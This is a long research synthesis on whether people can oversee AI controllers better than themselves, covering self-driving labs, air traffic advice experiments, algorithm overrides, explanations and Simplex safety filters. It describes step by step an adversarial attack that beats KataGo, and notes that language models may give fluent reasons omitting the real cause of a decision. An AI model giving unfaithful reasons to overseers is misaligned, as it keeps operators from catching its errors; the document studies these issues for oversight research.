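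Szymanski and colleagues investigated the 17 targets that the A-Lab did not obtain and attributed 11 of the failures to slow reactions. They traced another failure, involving a compound of ytterbium and molybdenum, to a poor choice in the database's calculations, which had made the target look more stable than it probably is. Only people who understood those calculations could have found this. Reported successes prompted no such search, because the A-Lab moved on to other targets.

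The case gives limited support to the claim that review weakens as controllers improve. Review did fail at first, but the A-Lab was not better than its critics at reading diffraction patterns. It produced results faster than specialists examined them. This problem is closer to the shortage of attention that AI safety researchers first described than to a shortage of knowledge. Hiring more specialists would help, but Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to analyse every sample.

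The case also does not measure how good reviewers are, since the critics chose to examine a prominent claim they already doubted. It is unclear how often chemists make the same mistakes without robots.

Later work suggests that the difficulty persists. Latturner, a chemist quoted in Chemistry World, concluded that AI systems would need training to handle metals that share positions, and that until then a knowledgeable person must analyse the data. In *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, a seminar given almost two years after the original article, Juelsholt (2025) said that prediction tools still often mistake known disordered materials for new ordered ones. One of his examples is TaCr₂O₆, which Microsoft's MatterGen model predicted as a new compound. When chemists made it, they found that the tantalum and chromium were disordered.

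### Laboratories directed by language models

At the A-Lab, models trained on scientific text only helped choose the first recipes. In newer systems, a language model may direct the whole process. ChemAgents, published in 2025, has a central "Task Manager" that coordinates four agents: one reads the literature, one designs experiments, one runs calculations and one operates the robots. A reviewer can read what such agents write to each other, which is an advantage over having to read network weights. But agents that rely on similar models may make the same mistake, and Zhu and Cai list such correlated failures among the drawbacks of multi-agent systems. For example, if the agent that reads the literature does not recognise a disordered material as a version of the target, the agent that designs the experiment may not either.

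There is little evidence that these laboratories can run reliably without supervision. Zhu and Cai, who reviewed work up to August 2026, conclude that some tasks have proved feasible for self-driving laboratories under particular conditions. Published experiments with Coscientist and ChemCrow, two earlier systems that used language models for chemistry, provide little information about rare hazards, long unattended operation or transfer to other instruments. A system that succeeds in a demonstration may still need an expert to diagnose later failures.

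Some of the checking is becoming automatic. Robots in most self-driving laboratories handle samples without detecting errors as they happen, according to an abstract republished by the laboratory-equipment maker Chemspeed (2026). The abstract introduces LIRA, which uses a model that processes images and text to inspect the robot's work and help it adapt. LIRA addresses the third step in the table, where an ordinary technician can also recognise many problems. At the A-Lab, equipment faults occurred at an average rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half, and staff could fix them without stopping the other stations. Visual inspection would not have shown that a correctly handled powder was an already known material.

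Zhu and Cai recommend checking the later steps by comparing the actual result with the original goal instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. In a laboratory, that could mean using a second kind of measurement or a specialist who has not seen the model's answer. They also suggest that a laboratory restricted to approved procedures, with physical interlocks, may deserve more trust than an agent that seems less consequential but has unrestricted access to networks and passwords. People approve the kinds of experiment in advance, so they need not judge each one. This limits what the robots can do, but a laboratory that follows the approved procedures perfectly can still misidentify what it has made.

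## Experiments on people judging decisions better than their own

Experiments can test reviewers more directly than the A-Lab dispute did, because researchers choose what people review and can often work out beforehand which decisions are good. Air traffic control is the closest match to a control room, because professionals direct moving equipment through a screen and have little time to act. Researchers have used air traffic control to test whether people refuse advice because it is poor or because it differs from what they would have done.

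### Air traffic controllers who refused their own solutions

On high-altitude routes, two aircraft are in conflict if they are about to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other at nearly the same height. An air traffic controller can usually resolve a conflict in several safe ways, such as turning either aircraft left or right. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes an experiment from a project with Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst, in which 16 air traffic controllers from Shannon, Ireland, judged solutions to such conflicts:

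1. In the first week, the participants directed simulated traffic by hand. Each two-minute scenario contained one conflict that the researchers had planned. It came back in several versions, with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed.
2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advice.
3. In the last week, the same people handled the same traffic with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advice replayed the participant's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable one. Participants had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice.

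| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 192 of 256 (75%) | 145 of 256 (57%) |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Participants refused 25% of their own solutions and 43% of their colleagues'. They said afterwards that they had not recognised any of the replays. All the advice was safe, so the gap of 18 percentage points comes from how closely the advice matched the participant's own way of working. But because participants refused a quarter of their own solutions too, more than half of the refusals of colleagues' solutions might have happened whatever the style of the advice.

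Some of these refusals may still have been reasonable. The planned conflicts favoured certain solutions, for example because they required shorter detours, and a colleague's solution could have been safe but inefficient. The researchers had also encouraged participants to find solutions they preferred, and had told them that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not always in the best way. A refusal therefore didn't mean the participant thought the advice was dangerous.

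The experiment included no harmful decisions, so it measures how often people refuse harmless ones but not how often they catch harmful ones. The refusal rates are higher than the 20% rate at which the operator flagged harmless decisions in the earlier base-rate example.

The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as the source of the solution did. Participants accepted 75% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that they did not fully evaluate the advice under time pressure. If so, a plant's operators might question a controller less during an emergency than during quiet periods.

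In some runs the advice took effect after 15 seconds unless the participant rejected it, and in the others it lapsed unless they accepted it. The choice of rule made no detectable difference, probably because participants nearly always answered in time. The result may not apply to a controller that makes a decision every few minutes all day, since an operator who stops answering would approve everything under the first rule and nothing under the second.

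### Whether the refusals came from inconsistency or distrust

The participants may have refused their own solutions because they distrust automation, dislike advice from anyone, or do not always solve a conflict the same way. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked into these possibilities with 14 Swedish air traffic controllers. Each controller first resolved the same conflict four times by hand, without being told it was the same one.

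All 14 participants kept to some pattern in at least three of the four attempts, such as steering the aircraft they had chosen behind the other one. They were less consistent about which aircraft to turn and in which direction. Seven regularly sent aircraft A behind aircraft B. When the researchers later asked all 14 how they would prefer to solve the conflict, none described that solution and four described the opposite.

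An exact replay of a person's decision can therefore differ from what that person would do, or say they prefer, a few weeks later. This could explain the refusals at Shannon even if the participants did not distrust automation. It also means that an operator who compares a controller's action with the one they would prefer is using a standard that changes from day to day.

To test for distrust, the researchers told five experienced participants that some advice came from a human colleague and some from automation. The participants accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, which left too few refusals to compare the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. Some also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance rates can overstate how convinced reviewers are.

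Nine trainees in the same study accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. This small difference could easily be due to chance. Overall acceptance was 66% at Shannon, 72% among the trainees and 95% among the experienced Swedish participants. People doing much the same job can refuse safe advice at very different rates, so a rate measured in one control room is a poor guide to another.

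### Advice from an optimiser

The advice in both studies came from people, so an air traffic controller might have thought of any of it. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues also tested advice from an optimiser that ignored human preferences. They tested it on 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden, alongside advice modelled on each participant's own solutions and on those of the whole group. Participants could change the advice before carrying it out, for example by adding five degrees to a turn.

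The table gives results for one of the study's two conflicts. Distances are in nautical miles, and the last three rows show how far, on average, participants moved the aircraft from the separation the advice was meant to produce.

| | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Separation the optimiser aimed for | 6.6 | 10.7 |
| Change to advice modelled on the participant | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Change to advice modelled on the group | 1.52 | 1.45 |
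| Change to the optimiser's advice | 0.54 | 2.02 |

Of the different kinds of advice, the Italian participants changed the optimiser's least and agreed with it most. The researchers had configured the optimiser differently in Sweden. In one conflict there, participants changed its advice more than the other kinds, although the pairwise differences were not statistically significant. In the other Swedish conflict, they clearly agreed with the optimiser's advice least.

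Much of the variation came from the distance between the aircraft. Participants who usually left a margin close to the optimiser's target tended to respond better to its advice. In one Italian comparison, the half whose habits were closest to the target typically left the separation unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. People were reacting to a specific feature that they could see and had an opinion about, and did not reject the advice merely because it came from a machine.

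That opinion was not necessarily a better judgement of safety. All the target separations in the table are above the 5-mile minimum. A wider margin leaves more room for error but usually means a longer detour, and the profession has not agreed how to balance the two. Westin and colleagues suggest that future systems could let each person adjust the margin. People could then set it once instead of rejecting the optimiser's solutions over it for each pair of aircraft, and a refusal would be more likely to mean that something else was wrong.

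The imitations of individual participants were not very reliable, because each was based on six solutions to a conflict and most participants had varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction or how far. The personalised advice may therefore have matched participants poorly, which could partly explain why the Italian participants preferred the optimiser's advice.

### When overriding an algorithm pays

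*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested what happened when merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts could override a data-driven tool for stock decisions. On average, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

The average combines opposite effects on different products. Overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a tool built on past data has little data on a new part, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need it. When a part has ten years of sales records, the merchant's hunch is less likely to improve on the tool's decision.

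The fashion retailer Zalando let researchers block managers' overrides of its pricing algorithm. According to *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024), the software normally makes weekly forecasts of demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts. An optimiser then chooses a discount between 0% and 70% to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Managers who specialise in one type of clothing can replace that discount with a deeper one.

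These managers follow fashion trends that are hard to put into data, but they have to set the same discount for a product in every country. Suppose a coat sells badly in Spain and well in Sweden. If a manager notices the trouble in Spain and cuts the price by 30%, Swedish customers who would have paid more also get the discount. An override can therefore reflect useful information and still be costly because it applies to every country.

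The researchers ranked overrides in advance by comparing the profit margins that the company's forecasts predicted for the manager's price and the algorithm's price. They then ran two experiments:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 32,000 in 12 countries | 650,000 in 8 countries |
| Overrides blocked | Only some that ranked poorly | All, whatever their rank |
| Overall effect of blocking | Higher profit | Lower revenue, no significant change in profit |

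In the first experiment, the worst-ranked overrides did the most damage. In the second, the best-ranked overrides increased profit. Blocking poorly ranked ones again seemed to help, but the effect was not statistically significant. The company would probably do best by keeping the well-ranked overrides and blocking the poorly ranked ones. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, but random assignment makes it harder to attribute the results to their choice of products.

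A plant owner could use the same method to decide which of an operator's overrides to allow, but the risk would be greater. Zalando's ranking depends on its own forecasts, and if the forecast for a coat is wrong, the company loses some profit on that coat. If a grid controller's forecast omits a power station that is running, as happened at TenneT, a filter based on that forecast could block the override that would prevent an overload. The method suits decisions where a mistaken block does little harm and the results come back within weeks.

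Some overrides happen because people cannot easily carry out the algorithm's plan. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouse workers at Alibaba. An algorithm told the workers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. They departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

The researchers distinguish departures based on information from those caused by complexity. A worker who knows that a coat can be folded smaller than its listed size may have a better plan than the algorithm. But if only one arrangement fits eight items into a small box, a worker who can't find it will use a bigger box, even though the algorithm's plan is correct.

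Sun and colleagues then changed the algorithm instead of forbidding workers to depart from its instructions. The new version predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box. It assigned those packages a larger box from the start, which could cost more in materials but saved more by avoiding delays, according to Washington University's Olin Blog. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages that the new version targeted, workers moved 23.8% to a larger box, compared with 29.5% under the old version, and average packing time was 4.5% lower.

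The new instructions used space less efficiently in theory but worked better when people had to follow them. The same can be true of a controller's advice if operators have to carry it out by hand, as they once did at Google's data centres. Operators who override a plan because it is too complex may be responding to a real defect, even if they cannot describe it. The experiment compared two algorithms, so it does not show how much time Alibaba would have saved by preventing all departures from the instructions.

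### People and AI together, compared with the better of the two

Results from retailers might not apply to other work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task. The paper compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone.

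On average, the combination of people and AI did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), though it still did better than people working alone. People therefore often reduced the performance of an AI system that was already better than they were.

Two of the experiments show how the accuracy of people and AI together depends on who is better at the task. In one, participants tried to recognise fake hotel reviews. The AI system was right 73% of the time and people 55%, while together they reached 69%. In the other, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI system 73%, but together they reached 90%. The people judging birds knew enough to recognise many of the system's mistakes, whereas those judging reviews mostly did not.

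The same pattern appeared across the pooled experiments. Combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better than the AI system and to lose when the system was better. They also tended to lose on tasks that involved making a decision, and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. An operator who chooses whether to accept a controller's action is making a decision, and a superhuman controller is by definition better than the operator on its stated measure, so the typical plant belongs in the less favourable group on both counts.

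This is the best broad evidence that review can make a strong system worse, but it does not show that improving a given system would make its reviewers less useful, because the pooled experiments differed in tasks and participants as well as AI quality. Most also scored average performance, which normally counts every mistake equally, so they do not show whether people prevented the rare, serious mistakes that could make review worthwhile.

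### Blunders by superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. A connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The best programs have been far stronger than human professionals for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program to find weaknesses in one of them, KataGo.

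The attacking program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy to predict its replies. It learned a strategy that works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker builds a small group of stones inside an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds this group, so that its own stones form a ring.
3. The attacker places stones around the outside of the ring.
4. KataGo does not react to the danger until it is too late, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

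A program that amateurs could beat won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned its strategy and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. A reasonably experienced player can see that KataGo's ring of stones is running out of empty points.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: practice on hand-made positions of this kind, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 78% to 91% of their games. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

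These results are a strong argument against always obeying a system because it is better on average. KataGo could outplay any professional in an ordinary game and still miss a threat that an amateur would notice. The results are also evidence that people can judge some of what a superhuman system does. People could see that KataGo's stones were about to be captured without understanding its strategy.

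The results are weaker evidence that people would catch such mistakes in time. Professionals and amateurs had studied the games of superhuman programs for years, but a program trained to find weaknesses discovered this one first. The researchers also did not ask anyone to watch KataGo play and step in when it blundered. A watcher would have had to tell the fatal ring from the many strange moves that turn out to be brilliant. Someone who had seen the attack before could do this much more easily.

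The harm is also unusually easy to see in Go. Both players see the whole board, and the rules define exactly when a group is lost. A plant operator, by contrast, may be unable to see a crack in a weld, or may disagree with a colleague about how much wear is acceptable.

A plant normally has no opponent steering it towards the controller's weak points, so such blunders may be rarer than the attackers' results suggest. But faults and unfamiliar conditions can expose the same kind of weakness, so plant owners have reason to search for these situations with software before they arise in the plant. They could then teach operators to recognise the resulting mistakes.

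### What a test with plant operators would need

None of these experiments tested working plant operators with a controller they could not understand. The air traffic studies used professionals, but most of the advice came from human solutions, and the optimiser's advice consisted of simple turns. The Shannon simulator also ran at four times normal speed, with no wind and every aircraft at the same height. The retailers' staff were doing their real jobs, but not controlling a physical process. KataGo played far better than the researchers, but nobody was supervising it.

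People who run control rooms may need to know how well operators can judge decisions better than their own before researchers have found out. Mussi and colleagues describe a proposed AI system that would decide when to split or merge the sectors of airspace that air traffic controllers manage. At its highest level of automation, people would revise a plan only after the system had put it into effect. Mussi and colleagues say it is an open question how far people can really oversee such a system.

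A direct test would give the same operators a weaker and a stronger controller, include harmful and harmless decisions that look equally odd, and count how many of each the operators stopped. But a strong controller makes few harmful decisions. If 1% of its odd decisions are harmful, researchers need about 5,000 odd decisions to collect 50 harmful ones. At 15 seconds each, that is about 21 hours of continuous judging. If the operators caught 40 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would still be roughly 69% to 91%.

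The researchers could save time by making half the decisions harmful, so that 100 decisions would be enough. But operators who see a harmful decision every 30 seconds will probably watch more closely than those who see one a month. The short test would measure how well people recognise harm when they expect it, and might overstate how well they would do on an ordinary night shift.

The researchers also need to know which decisions are harmful. In the air traffic studies, they could calculate whether two aircraft would pass too close together. For a controller whose decisions no expert can judge, they would have to carry out each decision and observe the result, probably in a simulator. A simulator test could include only the kinds of harm that the simulator reproduces, so it would leave out a cracked weld or worn bearing that nobody had thought to model.

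## Explanations: do they help people catch bad decisions?

An operator who cannot judge an odd decision from the action alone may be able to judge it with more information. Peter Pellerzi might have been less puzzled when Google's controller turned down a chiller if his screen had shown the weather forecast behind the decision. But an explanation can also persuade an operator to accept a bad decision. In most experiments, people who received explanations accepted more advice, or liked it more, without getting better at noticing when it was wrong.

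### Four explanations of one decision

Suppose a cooling controller lowers the condenser-water setpoint from 24°C to 21°C, much as BCOOLER tended to do, and the operator would have left it at 24°C. Engineers could explain the decision in at least four ways:

| Explanation | How engineers produce it | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that mattered | Vary the inputs slightly many times and fit a simple formula to the changes in the output | Outdoor humidity 50%, cooling load 30%, time of day 20% |
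| Predicted consequences | Run a model of the plant with both setpoints | At 21°C: towers 60 kW, chillers 300 kW. At 24°C: towers 35 kW, chillers 340 kW |
| Reward split into parts | Train a separate prediction for each part of the reward | Compared with 24°C, per day: electricity +$36, fan wear −$6, risk of breaking a limit −$2 |
| Decision tree | Train a set of yes-or-no tests to imitate the policy | Humidity below 50% and load below 60%, so 21°C |

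The operator can't tell from the list of inputs whether 21°C is a good choice. The list can still reveal a serious mistake, for example if the most influential input comes from a sensor the operator knows is broken.

The predicted consequences are more useful, because the operator can check the 60 kW against a meter once the towers speed up. They also help explain why the controller did not do the usual thing, which an operator is likely to wonder about. But the model's predictions may be wrong, and they may leave out some kinds of harm.

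Splitting the reward shows that the controller accepts $6 of wear to save $36 of electricity, which an engineer could not see from a single total of $28. An engineer who thinks $6 is far too low for the wear can then correct the reward. If the reward has no term for wear, the split will not show any wear.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Decision trees look like the most complete of these explanations, because they cover every situation. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that turns a neural-network policy into a tree:

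1. The network controls a simulated process while the software records each state and the action the network chose there.
2. The software gives each state s a weight of V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the total future reward from following the network, and min Q(s, a) is the total from taking the worst available action first and following the network afterwards.
3. The software samples states in proportion to their weights and trains a tree to predict the network's actions in them.
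4. The tree controls the process, and the software adds the states it reaches to the records, along with the actions the network would have chosen. It then repeats the last three steps several times and keeps the best tree.

A state where the best and worst actions lead to total rewards of 100 and 99 has a weight of 1, while a state where they lead to 100 and 20 has a weight of 80. The tree therefore copies the network most closely where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. The fourth step matters because an imperfect tree gets into situations the network would have avoided, and it has to learn what to do there.

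For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that scored as well as the network, whereas an older method needed 7,967. Balancing a pole on a moving cart took three nodes. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly lower than the network (4,014 against 4,189). *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance, so they could be smaller.

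The Pong tree contains 384 tests. An operator could trace the few that led to one action, but could hardly keep the whole strategy in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that software can always list the rules behind an action in a VIPER tree, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves.

A tree can also differ from the policy it imitates. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in trials. A verification program then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The original network did not make this mistake. If a plant keeps the network in charge and shows operators the tree, they may worry about a fault that the network does not have, or miss one that only the network has. This problem disappears if the tree runs the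 plant, because operators can then read the actual controller, as Google's engineers can read the formula that ranks its machines.

### More acceptance is not better detection

An explanation can make people accept more advice, help them understand how the controller works, or help them detect wrong advice. Studies that report only the share of correct final decisions can easily confuse these effects. Suppose a controller makes 90 good decisions and 10 harmful ones. Without explanations, the operator accepts 70% of each, and with explanations 90% of each:

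| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good decisions accepted | 63 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Harmful decisions rejected | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct responses | 66 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

The operator cannot tell good decisions from harmful ones with or without the explanations, and stops fewer of the harmful ones with them, even though the explanations seem to have helped a great deal. Better understanding would not necessarily solve this, because an operator might learn to predict that the controller will lower the setpoint on dry days and still not know whether this damages the fans.

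*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) points out that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations used AI systems much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

To remove this effect, Bansal and colleagues made the AI system about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who received advice also saw the system's confidence in it. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was a set of highlighted words or phrases, and for logic questions, it was a short argument written by an expert.

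In the beer task, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. People who saw the system's advice and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding highlights for the recommended answer resulted in 88%, and explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the other tasks either. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so they tended to increase accuracy when it was right and reduce accuracy when it was wrong.

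Highlights chosen by an expert did no better than those chosen by software, although participants liked them more. In the beer task, 70% of participants who saw the expert's highlights found the system's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the system's confidence.

Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI system was wrong about a book review, people who saw its reasons did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of its mistakes in that task were easy for people to recognise, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less after seeing them. Operators of a superhuman controller may not see many such mistakes to learn from.

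### Explanations that people can check

People may accept wrong advice because checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea on 731 people in five online studies. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance, which is how often people accepted the system's wrong answers.

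Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path leading to it. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. The path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50. People could solve the smallest mazes quickly without help, so the path saved them little work. In the largest ones, following the path was much easier than searching for a route.

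Describing the same path in words, such as "left, up, right", did not reduce over-reliance. Participants had to trace the directions on the maze, and many apparently did not bother. Over-reliance also fell when participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent. In the clearest display, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate of over-reliance may not be zero.

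These results suggest that a control room should plot a forecast crossing a temperature limit rather than describe it in a paragraph. But every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible mistake, which isn't always true in plants. For example, if a simulator omits a running power station, its forecast for a bad switching plan can show every power line within its limit.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. The paper compares 29 tasks from published studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not beat the better of the two. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the recommendation and the AI's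 confidence, without an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but it comes from grouping studies whose results were already known, and five is a small number. The tasks that allowed verification also differ from the others in subject and difficulty. None of the 29 involved running a plant. The closest was choosing a treatment for sepsis, where a list of influential inputs did not help doctors and software together outperform either alone.

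Fok and Weld's maze example shows that an explanation can help people verify one claim about a decision but not another. A highlighted path proves that an exit is reachable, because anyone can follow it, but it doesn't prove that this exit is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld suggest that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit to verify that. Similarly, a power-flow calculation can show that a switching plan relieves an overloaded line, but not that it is the cheapest of a billion plans.

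Operators reviewing a plan for safety often don't need to know whether it is the best one. If a calculation shows that no line will exceed its limit, they can accept the plan as safe in that respect and measure its cost later. Explanations may therefore help operators rule out certain kinds of harm even when they don't understand the controller's overall strategy.

Checking the reasons can also mislead people about the decision. Fok and Weld point out that a system may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one. For example, an operator may reasonably object to a setpoint based on the time of day, but the setpoint might still be correct. Rejecting it would then lose the savings, and the operator would have to find another.

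Koster's proposed redesign of TenneT's switching tool fits this account, because operators could compare the tool's updated forecasts with live measurements. A list of influential inputs would only describe how the software reached a plan.

An operator can be right to accept a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time. When the person is unsure, they should accept the system's answer. But an operator who always does this isn't checking anything, so their approval doesn't protect the plant. Fok and Weld call it arguably naive to think that people provide meaningful oversight when explanations merely lead them to trust a superhuman system blindly.

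### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Researchers could teach reviewers some of what the system has learned instead of explaining each decision. One ambitious attempt used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of the patterns inside its network correspond to ideas that chess players already use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for ideas that were new to people.

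The method starts from positions on which an earlier and a later version of AlphaZero disagree:

1. For each position, the software takes the sequence of moves that AlphaZero prefers and some inferior alternatives. It records the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers z, after each move.
2. It looks for a direction v in these numbers such that v · z is higher along the preferred sequence than along the inferior ones, or consistently lower if the plan avoids something. It favours directions that use few of the numbers. Each direction is a candidate concept.
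3. It finds other positions that fit the concept and uses some of them to train a weaker version of AlphaZero. A useful concept should help this student choose better moves in positions it has not seen. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. It checks whether patterns from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games do. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

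Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve chess puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not describe the concepts to them in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
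|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The seemingly wasted move mattered because the pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen a few moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

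This is the best evidence that training can raise decisions from the third level of evaluability to the second, where people recognise a good decision once they see it. Staff at the Yokkaichi chemical plant also say they have learned from their controller, but nobody has tested them on new cases.

Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. It had four participants and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could come from easier puzzles or from learning to expect surprising moves. Even after the lessons, these exceptional players missed more than half the new puzzles.

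The study also counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's. None of the puzzles tested whether a grandmaster would notice a bad move by AlphaZero, so the results only show that people can learn to imitate a stronger system in some positions. A similar course for plant operators should include some of the controller's harmful decisions. It might also need frequent updates, since engineers retrained BCOOLER's networks every day.

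### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the system reached its decision. A simple formula fitted to a network's behaviour only approximates the network, and the faulty Pong tree shows how such an imitation can go wrong. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets people verify the decision. A forecast that correctly shows a plan will keep every line within its limit is useful even if the controller never made that forecast. The full list of a controller's weights would be perfectly faithful but almost useless to an operator.

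Faithfulness matters more to someone who has to predict later decisions. Suppose an explanation attributes a lower setpoint to dry weather, but the real cause is a drifting sensor. The setpoint may do no harm today, so checking its consequences might not reveal the problem. An engineer who believes the explanation will expect the setpoint to return to normal when the weather changes, but the sensor will still be drifting.

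Engineers can test such a claim by changing only the humidity in the controller's input. If the setpoint does not move, humidity was probably not the reason, at least not by itself. They can then change the sensor reading that the explanation left out. These tests take more work than reading the explanation, but engineers can run them offline without disturbing the plant.

Controllers that use language models make the difficulty less obvious, because they can give reasons in fluent sentences. A model can write a sensible argument for an action and leave out the input that changed its choice. Training on people's ratings could make this worse by rewarding reasons that sound convincing, much as it could favour the "human simulator" in the SmartVault example. Fok and Weld note that people also often reach an answer quickly and construct reasons afterwards, so their written reasons are not a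 reliable record of their thinking either.

Operators can still use the written reasons as a list of claims to check. If a language model writes that a plan will keep a line below 95% of its limit, an engineer can check this by running the plan in a simulator. If it writes that the plan is the safest available, the operator has little to check unless someone proposes a safer one. In debate, that task falls to the opposing AI system.

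## Safety limits that can be checked without understanding the action

Software can check every action against limits such as a power line's maximum load, without anyone knowing why the controller chose it. This safety filter needs a limit, a sensor reading and a way to predict the action's effect, but it doesn't need to establish whether the action is good. The check stays the same however strange the action looks, and it doesn't get harder as the controller improves. It protects the plant only if the limits, predictions and sensor readings are correct.

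### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has three parts: an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers have analysed thoroughly, and a rule for switching between them. It works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The switching rule works out the worst state the plant could reach before the next check.
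3. If the simple controller could still keep the plant within its limits from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over until the plant is well away from its limits.

Suppose chilled water must stay at or below 45°F, and it can warm by at most 0.2°F a minute. The simple controller needs five minutes to start another chiller and stop the warming, so it must take over by 44°F. If the rule runs only every five minutes, the water can warm by another degree between checks, so the handover has to come at 43°F. With a check every minute, the advanced controller can keep control up to 43.8°F, which gives it more freedom without weakening the protection.

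Simplex switches to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent a breach, whereas BCOOLER's automatic handover could come after one. Simplex requires more analysis, because engineers must show that the simple controller works from every state in which it might have to take over.

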